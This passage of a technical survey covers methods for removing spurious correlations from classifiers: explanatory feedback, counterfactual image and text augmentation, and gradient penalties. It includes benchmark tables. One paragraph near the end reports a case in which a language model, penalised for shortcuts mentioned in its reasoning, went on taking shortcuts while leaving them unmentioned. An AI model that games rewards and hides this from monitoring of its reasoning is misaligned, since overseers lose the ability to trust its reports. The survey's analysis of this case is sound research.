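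A second experiment used the full loop on a task where the labels fit two rules equally well. The images were 5 × 5 grids of coloured pixels, and each satisfied either both rules or neither. One rule was that the four corners have the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. The simulated annotator chose one rule and marked any pixels in the explanations that the rule didn't use as irrelevant. A support vector machine that favours solutions with few features moved clearly towards the chosen rule, even when it would otherwise have favoured the other. A standard support vector machine, which spreads weight over many features, hardly changed.

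For text, Teso and Kersting returned to the Christianity and atheism posts of 20 Newsgroups. The explanations from logistic regression agreed consistently better with the list of relevant words when the model was trained with corrections than without them. Two choices in the setup weaken this result as evidence about spurious correlations. Teso and Kersting had removed the headers beforehand, so "Posting" was no longer in the data. They had also drawn up the list by feature selection, which typically picks words that predict the labels in the data at hand, and so would probably have counted "Posting" as relevant had the headers been kept.

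In all these experiments, the corrections were correct and complete. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight if the annotator is unreliable. In a longer version, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), they add that explanations from a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse people. They recommend hiding these explanations for the first few rounds.

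### CFKD: altering an image until the prediction flips

CAIPI depends on an explanation that can display the false clue and on an annotator who can point to it. Bender and colleagues, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, avoid both requirements with a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

1. Take a training image and choose a label other than its own.
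2. Use a generative image model to alter the image, as little as possible, until the classifier predicts the chosen label.
3. Show both versions to a *teacher*, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it has, give the altered image the chosen label. If it hasn't, keep the original label.
5. Add the altered images to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

For example, a classifier that detects blond hair may have been trained on few pictures of blond men and learned to associate blondness with women. When the generator alters a picture of a blond woman to make the classifier predict "not blond", the result is sometimes a blond man. The teacher only has to see that the hair is still blond. The picture is then added to the training set with the label "blond", which gives the classifier another example of a blond man. Nobody has to suspect beforehand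 that the classifier is using sex as a clue, and the alteration could equally be a change in size or colour tone.

Step 4 follows the text of Bender and colleagues' paper, but their pseudocode adds only the images that keep their original label, which are the ones that contradict the classifier.

Validation images usually have the same flaw, so Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring how often the teacher agrees that an altered validation image has changed class. As the classifier improves, flipping its prediction should increasingly require changing the right feature.

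They tested CFKD on five tasks. The score is the average of the accuracies on four groups of images, each of the two classes with and without the false clue, so guessing would score about 50%. The third column of figures gives the best result among four other repair methods, two that rebalance the groups and two that suppress the clue inside the network.

| Task (false clue) | Original | Same generator, no teacher | Best rival | CFKD |
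|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The follicle images come from toxicity tests on rats and contain a naturally occurring false clue, size. Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, and 82% of the 1,507 images fit that pattern, but biologists classify follicles by their layers of cells. For the other four tasks, the researchers set the correlation strength to 0.96 and used 1,000 images.

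Random alterations by the same kind of image model helped little or not at all (second column of figures). With the control teacher, which gave random verdicts, the classifier's performance fell back to chance. This shows that bad feedback does damage, but the control is a poor test of whether extra images alone would help, because many of the random labels were wrong.

The rival methods were given perfect information about which group each image belonged to, which Bender and colleagues regard as a handicap for CFKD. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher was usually a network trained on data without the false correlation. A developer with such data could simply use that network. A human served as the teacher only on the square task, with a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of feedback. This feedback improved the classifier, but less than the network's did. The table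 therefore mostly shows what nearly perfect answers from a teacher can achieve. CFKD's developers ran these comparisons themselves, although independent comparisons that include CFKD also exist.

The results depend heavily on the generator. When three older generators replaced the one Bender and colleagues favour, scores on the cancer task were between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the repair. On the square task, two of the three produced no improvement. If a generator alters the wrong things or fails to flip the prediction, even a perfect teacher has nothing useful to judge. The gains on the cancer task were also smaller when the classifier was built on UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images. CFKD raised the score of a fine-tuned UNI classifier from 67.9% to 70.6%, compared with a rise from 55.3% to 78.7% for a network trained from scratch. Unlike methods that rebalance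 existing groups, CFKD still works when the training set contains no exceptions to the correlation, because it can generate them.

### What feedback on features saves

Theorists have asked how much an annotator's knowledge of relevant features helps, compared with labels alone. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) model documents as mixtures of *T* topics. Each topic in a subset *P* is predictive, meaning that it indicates one of *k* labels, and the rest are ambiguous. A document's label comes from one of its predictive topics, drawn at random in proportion to their shares of the text.

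The learner has to work out which topic indicates which label. Poulis and Dasgupta prove that finding even one assignment consistent with a set of labelled documents is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If annotators also highlight telling words, a program can simply count how often each topic accompanies each label. When the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents it needs grows in proportion to

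|*P*| ln(*Tk*)

With 200 topics and 20 labels, the logarithm is about 8.3. Doubling the number of topics while keeping the same predictive ones raises it only to 9.0, so irrelevant topics have very little effect. The result assumes that every document contains a predictive topic and that annotators do not systematically overlook any of these topics. It also assumes that the words annotators highlight from a predictive topic come with the right label at least four times as often as with any particular wrong one.

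In simulations on six text collections, this kind of feedback helped most when labels were scarce and less as labels accumulated. Poulis and Dasgupta also asked five people to label 50 newsgroup posts and select helpful words. In four of the five categories, the selected words predicted the label better than the other words did. The exception was the "for sale" category, where some annotators confused items for sale with posts about graphics or cars.

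These results concern how quickly a model learns what it would eventually learn from enough labels. But more labels from the same flawed source never correct a spurious correlation. Theory about saving labels therefore supports asking people about features, but it doesn't measure the benefit of removing a spurious correlation.

A year later, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, analysed an interaction closer to CAIPI's. The program classifies a seahorse as a mammal and gives as its reason the seahorse's similarity to a horse it has already seen. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates the two, "lives in water". The program keeps a list of rules, each a set of conditions an example must satisfy, and adds one condition after every mistake.

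The main theorem limits the total number of mistakes to *m*², where *m* is the number of underlying groups, such as land mammals or bony fish. The program never has more than one rule per group, and no rule has more than *m* conditions, because each condition added to a rule permanently excludes a whole group. Every mistake adds a condition, so there are at most *m* × *m* mistakes. The limit does not depend on the number of available features, which may be infinite. One run used a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and a simulated teacher that picked separating features at random. The program made 14 mistakes before it classified all the animals correctly.

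This theorem requires a lot of the teacher. All the examples in a group must have the same label, a single feature must separate any two groups with different labels, and the teacher must name a feature shared by every example in one group and by none in the other. A NIPS (2018) reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* was concerned that the approach shifts the entire effort of producing the model to the user. That description is fair, because the algorithm's rules consist entirely of features the teacher supplied.

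Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later allowed the annotator to make errors and still obtained limits on the number of mistakes that do not depend on the number of features. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, replace the assumption about groups with an arbitrary set of possible teachers. They construct a problem in which a program with feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while no finite limit exists for a program that sees only labels. In ordinary learning from labels, a finite limit with a perfect teacher guarantees that, with an imperfect one, some algorithm's avoidable mistakes become negligible over time. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for feature feedback with some sets of teachers, but not in general. Good performance with a flawless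 simulated annotator therefore doesn't imply good performance with a fallible one, even in theory.

### Rewriting examples so that the label changes

CAIPI changes the irrelevant part of an example and keeps its label, whereas *counterfactually augmented data* changes the relevant part and reverses the label. An editor changes only what is needed to make the opposite label correct, for example by turning a hostile review of a horror film into a favourable one. Simple classifiers trained on the original film reviews gave "horror" a strongly negative weight and "romance" a strongly positive one. When the edited reviews are added, each film appears once with each label, and the genre words lose most of their weight.

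In the token example, suppose the editors rewrite all 200 posts into the other class but keep the token. Each class then has 200 posts, of which 80 + 10 = 90 (45%) contain the token. Every other irrelevant word that the editors leave in place also becomes equally common in both classes. The editors need to know only what makes a text belong to one class or the other, so nobody has to identify the false clues.

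Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a simple model of why this helps. A hidden factor influences both a relevant feature *x*₁ and an irrelevant feature *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label. If *x*₁ is measured exactly, linear regression gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. If the measurement of *x*₁ contains random noise with variance *s*, and every other variance and coefficient in the model is 1, the formulas give these weights:

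weight on *x*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*s*)

weight on *x*₂ = *s*/(3 + 2*s*)

With *s* = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *s* = 3 they are equal. The irrelevant feature becomes useful because it carries some of the information that the noise hides. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text acts like this noise. Rewriting removes any relation between *x*₂ and the label, so the weight on *x*₂ is zero however much noise there is. The argument assumes linear relations, normally distributed variables and editors who change only what is relevant. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and concede that real text is far messier.

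Their experiments on film reviews agree with it. They trained classifiers on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half rewritten, and tested them on other kinds of text. BERT is a pre-trained language model.

| Test data | SVM, original | SVM, half rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, half rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Twitter posts | 63.1% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
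| Yelp reviews | 81.9% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

Since the training sets are the same size, the gain comes from the rewriting. Another of their experiments bears on whether people are needed. When they substituted random words for the ones human editors had changed, an SVM trained on the result lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp, as one would expect if many of those words were false clues. This pattern did not appear when automatic attribution methods chose the words. High attribution shows that a model uses a word, but the word may still be irrelevant.

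Automatic rewriting has improved since 2020, when the four programs that Kaushik and colleagues tried all gave worse results than human editors. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that classifiers trained with its machine-written reviews did better than those trained with crowdsourced ones in most tests on other kinds of text. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid machine-written reviews equal to 4% of a large film-review collection helped more than adding manual ones, but accuracy on other kinds of text began to fall when the proportion reached 85%.

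### When the edits miss relevant features

Editors usually make the easiest change that flips the label. Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this can teach a model to ignore relevant features. If a text has two kinds of relevant feature and editors change only one, the other appears equally often with both labels, exactly as a false clue would.

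The first result is a proof that complete edits work in a model where each feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. For the false clues, this dependence holds in training but not in testing. If editors move all the relevant features to the typical values of the opposite class, linear regression on unlimited data gives the false clues no weight.

Incomplete edits change features that carry only a share *p* of the relevant signal, measured by the squared distance of the features' means from zero. Joshi and He assume that the relevant features and the false clues are equally strong and have unit variance, and they measure error by how far a model's outputs are from the ideal model's. They conclude that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when *p* is below about 0.767. Solving their equations under these assumptions seems to give a lower threshold of *p* =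 0.5, where the error with incomplete edits, (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)), equals the error without edits, 1/6. Under either threshold, editing less than half of the relevant signal produces a worse model than not editing the data.

Joshi and He then looked for this effect in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted crowd workers' edits by type, trained the language model RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on other insertions, against 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary examples, but 55.0% on edits that change a negation, against 69.3%. Training on broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, generalized better to other types. With the number of examples fixed, including more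 types of edit raised accuracy on a different dataset.

This may explain why the method did well on film reviews but less well on language inference. Reversing the opinion in a review usually means changing words throughout it, whereas changing one or two words can turn an inference into a contradiction. For inference, training on edited data beat training on the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. The advantage also depended on the model. On the other dataset, BERT scored slightly higher with edited data than with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but the better-trained RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%).

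Huang, Liu and Bowman had reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, they see no obvious value in paying crowd workers to edit examples for training under current procedures. But they suggest that expert guidance might direct the edits at particular false clues, which is close to what an explanation would contribute.

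Edits can also introduce or strengthen false clues. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that negation words were even more closely tied to contradiction in the edited data than in the original. On test examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, while those trained on ordinary data scored 63.3%. Editors who change only a word or two also leave pairs of sentences that share most of their words. A larger share of these pairs were valid inferences in the edited data than in the original, so a model can use the overlap as a clue too.

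## Comparisons on image models: changing the data or penalising the explanation

CAIPI and CFKD change the training examples and leave the training procedure alone. The main alternative is to keep the examples and add a penalty to the loss, which grows when the model's explanation gives weight to a region that someone has marked as irrelevant. Both approaches can use the same correction. Once someone has marked the sky in a picture of a bird, the developer can make copies with a different sky or penalise the model for relying on those pixels. Teso and colleagues list 15 methods for debugging models through explanations, of which seven add a term to the loss and five change the data. Researchers have mostly compared the two approaches on image classifiers, where they can plant a false clue and know exactly which pixels it occupies.

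### The penalty in "Right for the Right Reasons"

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient as the explanation. It measures how quickly the model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The annotator supplies a mask *A*, in which *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if pixel *j* of image *n* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

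1. −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ is the usual classification loss. *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class *k* for image *n*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others.
2. λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² is the penalty for wrong reasons. It adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, takes the gradient with respect to each pixel value *x*ₙⱼ, discards the gradients of unmarked pixels and squares the rest.
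3. λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ² is weight decay on the parameters θ.

In a two-class classifier that computes the probability *p* of one class from a weighted sum of pixels, the second term penalises an irrelevant pixel with weight *w* by λ₁(1 − 2*p*)²*w*², or 0.64λ₁*w*² when *p* is 0.9. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking *w*, as intended, or by moving *p* towards 0.5, which only makes the model less confident. The classification loss counteracts the second effect, so the balance between the terms matters.

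Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, but if that data contains the same false clue, they would end up choosing a weak penalty or none. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal in size. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference to accuracy, but with a far larger λ₁ the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the model's predictions were no better than chance.

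Input gradients also make the method fast enough to be practical, since training needs new explanations on every pass through the data. On the researchers' laptop, explaining one handwritten digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients.

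The main test used Decoy MNIST, in which each digit has a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. A small network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. With the penalty applied to every square, it matched its score on ordinary digits. On the two-rule grids of coloured pixels that Teso and Kersting later borrowed, masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of them. The masks were perfect because the experimenters had designed the images.

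With the penalty, the developer does not have to decide what to put in place of a marked region, which is difficult with photographs. But the penalty requires a model with gradients and a clue that someone can mark pixel by pixel. It also depends on an assumption, stated by Ross and colleagues, that constraining the explanation should change the model's behaviour if the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully.

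### A plant-disease classifier that relied on the agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a flaw that nobody had planted. They had 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The images were hyperspectral, recording many narrow bands of wavelengths from violet to near infrared. A neural network distinguished healthy discs from infected ones with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), which was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

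The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which computes attributions from the last convolutional layer of an image network. For infected discs, the heatmaps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected discs reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so it predicted the label well in this dataset.

A plant biologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers used this rule to make a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, so the biologist did not have to correct images one at a time. They then retrained the network with the penalty applied to the gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

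| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original hyperspectral images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour images | 89% | 87% |

We would expect a successful repair to cause a small loss on the original images, since the agar no longer helps. Schramowski and colleagues had no images free of the flaw, so they painted over the background to test the corrected network. The gain was 6 or 32 points depending on the paint, and neither set of painted images looks like photographs from a field or another laboratory. The uncorrected network must also have used the leaves to some extent, because it scored 81% when every test image had the same background.

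After the repair, the heatmaps for infected discs often picked out individual spots. However, the researchers had chosen λ₁ by inspecting heatmaps, so they had partly selected for good ones. With ordinary colour images, they tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got acceptable heatmaps in every run. They attribute this to the missing wavelengths, since the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the red, green and blue bands. A penalty can discourage a network from using one clue, but the images still have to contain a better one.

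They report a similar result for a classifier of everyday photographs, which had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner. The penalty removed the tag from the heatmaps, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Without a test on horse photographs that lacked the tag, it is unclear whether accuracy fell because the classifier lost a false clue or because the penalty damaged it.

### Altered copies against five other methods

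Schramowski and colleagues considered counterexamples equally valid for the leaves but did not try them. Teso and Kersting had found hardly any difference between a penalty and five altered copies per image on Fashion-MNIST with planted patches. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared CAIPI's altered copies with four penalties, each based on a different kind of explanation, and with HINT, which rewards the model for relying on relevant regions. Members of their own group had developed three of the six methods, including the altered copies.

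The experimenters used Decoy MNIST, Fashion-MNIST with the same kind of squares added, and a 2019 collection of photographs of benign or malignant skin lesions. Some of these photographs have a coloured patch beside the lesion. They supplied correct masks for every training image. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
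| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty using influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for relevant regions (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Trained without the squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

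On the images with planted squares, the altered copies and the input-gradient penalty both recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Results varied more among the penalties than between the best penalty and the altered copies. HINT did not improve accuracy on the clothing images, perhaps because rewarding a model for using the clothes doesn't stop it from using the square as well.

The methods differed more when the marks were bad. Friedrich and colleagues tried masks that covered only half of each square, and masks on an area that contained neither the square nor the object. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for digits and then clothing:

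| Method | Correct marks | Half the square | Irrelevant area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 |
| Penalty on input gradients | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 |
| Penalty using influence functions | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 |

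Altered copies were the least useful of these with half-marked squares, because half of the square remains in every copy and the model can still use it to predict the label. Meaningless marks had little effect on the results with altered copies. The penalty on contextual decomposition, a method that separates a region's contribution from the rest of the image, improved accuracy almost as much with meaningless marks as with correct ones, so its success is weak evidence of the feedback's value.

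The altered copies also needed considerably more corrected images than the input-gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen. This favours the penalty when people mark images by hand, at least for a clue that sits in one place, since nobody can draw a mask around the size of a cell or the colour tone of a whole slide.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs on clues of this kind, using the five tasks on which Bender and colleagues had tested CFKD: the brightness of a square, smiling, blond hair, cancer in tissue and the stage of ovarian follicles. For each of the first four, they made two training sets of 1,000 images. In the *symmetric* set, the false clue agrees with the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the *asymmetric* set, the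 clue is present in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each scarce group, such as blond men, therefore had only eight training images and two validation images. The follicle images kept their natural imbalance.

Ordinary validation did not reveal the flaw. On the symmetric cancer task, the uncorrected network scored 99.0% on validation data but 55.3% on a test set with equal groups. It also classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, which it had evidently memorised.

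Delzer and Bender applied five repairs to the same flawed networks:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a balanced subset of the images.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC estimates a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the false clue, then removes that component from every image's activations.
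- RR-ClArC uses the same direction *v* in a penalty, (∇ₐ*f*(*a*) · *v*)², where *a* stands for the activations and *f* for the output computed from them. This is Ross and colleagues' idea applied to a concept instead of a set of pixels.
- CFKD adds altered images that flipped the network's prediction without changing the true class.

The first four methods received correct group labels, which record each image's class and whether it contains the clue. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups.

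| Task | None | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
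| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD scored highest in six of the nine rows and second in two more. Its lead over RR-ClArC, the concept penalty, was narrower in each model's worst-scoring group, where CFKD averaged 63% over the nine rows and RR-ClArC 61%. On the symmetric cancer task, RR-ClArC's worst group reached 68.7%, compared with 45.9% for CFKD.

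This study does not independently confirm CFKD, because Bender developed the method and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. CFKD's scores on the symmetric tasks and the follicles match those in that paper to the decimal, so they appear to come from the same runs. The new evidence comes from the asymmetric versions and the tests of how developers would get group labels and choose settings.

The conditions also suited CFKD. Its teacher was again a network trained on data without the false correlation, and it judged four altered versions of every training and validation image. For a set of 1,000 images, that meant about 4,000 judgements, which would take a human expert days. DFR works best with images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. For most tasks it had only 32, and the network usually classified them perfectly already, which left almost no loss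 to learn from. Giving DFR extra images would have been unfair to the other methods, but its low scores reflect this shortage more than how well DFR works in general.

CFKD's one complete failure, on the asymmetric cancer task, was also hard to diagnose. Delzer and Bender, who are not pathologists, could find nothing wrong with the altered tissue. A developer in the same position would need a pathologist both to give the verdicts and to work out why the verdicts hadn't helped.

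### Clustering heatmaps to find the groups

CFKD needs no group labels, but the other four methods do, and real datasets seldom include them. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the reasons behind their predictions:

1. Compute a heatmap *h* for every image, either over the pixels or over the activations of an internal layer.
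2. Score the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, for example as exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Scores between heatmaps that are not near neighbours become zero.
3. Put the scores in a matrix *S* and their row totals in a diagonal matrix *D*. The eigenvectors of *I* − *D*⁻¹*S* with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates, which places images with similar heatmaps close together.
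4. Plot the images and look for clusters. A person then decides which clusters reflect a false clue, and every image in such a cluster gets the corresponding label.

This worked almost perfectly for the brightness of the square. For smiling, where the false clue was the opacity of a watermark, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the scarce groups, but only six belonged there. On the blond-hair task it produced no usable labels in either version, and the plots often grouped the images by background colour instead of by sex. In the cancer images, a black bar covering part of a few slides stood out more than the difference between hospitals.

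Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew what the false clue was and could tell when a plot had separated it. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would have produced the same labels. An unexpected cluster can still be informative, since the background colours and black bars may also have been false clues, but it doesn't supply labels for the clue the developer is trying to remove.

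With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's score on the symmetric smiling task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's score.

### Choosing settings with two validation images

Wrong labels were only part of the reason. On the symmetric square task, where SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Changes of this size come largely from how the researchers chose among the many versions of each repair.

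They picked the version with the best average group accuracy on validation data. When a scarce group has two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. In a symmetric task with four validation exceptions, a repaired network that classifies exceptions correctly half of the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tried 150 settings that each produced such a network, and the networks' errors were independent, about nine would get all four right by luck.

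Delzer and Bender found cases where a good repair was available but the flawed validation data did not identify it. For the asymmetric blond-hair task, P-ClArC worked best on test data when it removed the clue at the sixth layer, but the first layer looked best on the validation data. For the follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, and changing only the way it estimated the clue's direction would have given 81.1%. In the smiling task with SpRAy's labels, the version of RR-ClArC that ranked twelfth on validation data would have done about as well on test data as the best version with correct labels.

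Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they have few settings to tune. CFKD mostly ran with default settings, and its stopping rule is based on the teacher's rate of agreement, which is measured on many more cases than two images per group. The rule is only as reliable as the teacher. For all methods other than CFKD, a modest number of carefully labelled exceptions for validation might help more than a better repair algorithm.

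### Does a corrected explanation mean a corrected model?

Friedrich and colleagues measured explanations as well as accuracy. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of the marked area where a heatmap's attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the test-set average. They computed it with three kinds of explanation, regardless of which kind a method had used in training.

| Method | Digits: gradient | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Lesions: gradient | Lesions: Grad-CAM | Lesions: LIME |
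|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On the digits, training with each penalty nearly eliminated the square from the type of heatmap being penalised, but LIME still showed about a third of the square as active. Accuracy on squares of random shade had recovered by then, so the models were largely repaired even though the heatmaps gave conflicting results. Training on the altered copies lowered all three scores even though none of them was a training target, which makes those heatmaps more credible as evidence.

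The skin-lesion results show the opposite mismatch. The penalty on Grad-CAM cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 but left accuracy unchanged at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues regard the cleaner heatmaps as an improvement in themselves. But they had removed photographs with patches from the test set, so accuracy doesn't show whether a patch would still change a prediction. Adding patches to test images, or moving them from one class to the other, would have tested this directly. The heatmaps of one corrected model also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. The researchers had not known about this possible false clue, which a model could pick up after it stops using the patches.

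Penalising a gradient constrains the model itself, because the gradient is a property of the function the model computes, but the constraint is local. Decoy MNIST's training squares come in only ten shades, 25 grey levels apart. A network could ignore small changes around each shade and still give a different answer for each one, which would satisfy the penalty without repairing the model. The recovery on random shades shows that Ross and colleagues' network did not do this, but establishing that required this behavioural test.

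A language model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, is much more loosely connected to its behaviour than an input gradient is to an image classifier's. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this text. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty by writing something different while doing the same thing. An image classifier can't do this with an input gradient, because the gradient follows from its parameters. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

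Data repair avoids the direct version of this problem. An altered copy trains the model only on the label, so the explanation remains separate evidence of whether the repair worked. Developers can weaken that evidence if they keep choosing settings or stopping points by how good the explanations look, as Schramowski and colleagues did with their penalty. They can also bring the problem back by deleting a language model's training examples when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The remaining examples will include shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out, and the model may learn to take those. Selecting examples by what the model did, regardless of what it wrote, would avoid this, but it requires a way to detect shortcuts that the text doesn't mention.

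## Tests of whether people can find a flaw from an explanation

In the comparisons on images, the researchers supplied the location of every planted square. A developer who takes over a flawed model has no such information and must notice that something is wrong before correcting it. To test whether explanations help with this step, researchers train one model on data with a planted flaw and another on clean data, then show people explanations from both. If the explanations help, people should be less willing to recommend the flawed model. Some researchers instead measure how much the two models' explanations differ, without using human participants.

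Researchers who plant a flaw know what people should find, provided that the model has learned to use the planted clue. To check this, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, suggest testing the model on the original data, where it should do much worse if it relies on the clue. They argue that researchers should judge explanations by how much they help a developer to debug. They also want planted clues to look natural. In an earlier experiment, researchers had inserted the word "text" at a random point in positive sentences from film reviews and "video" in negative ones. The altered sentences were ungrammatical, so people could have spotted the clue in the raw data without any explanation.

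### Heat maps and four kinds of bug

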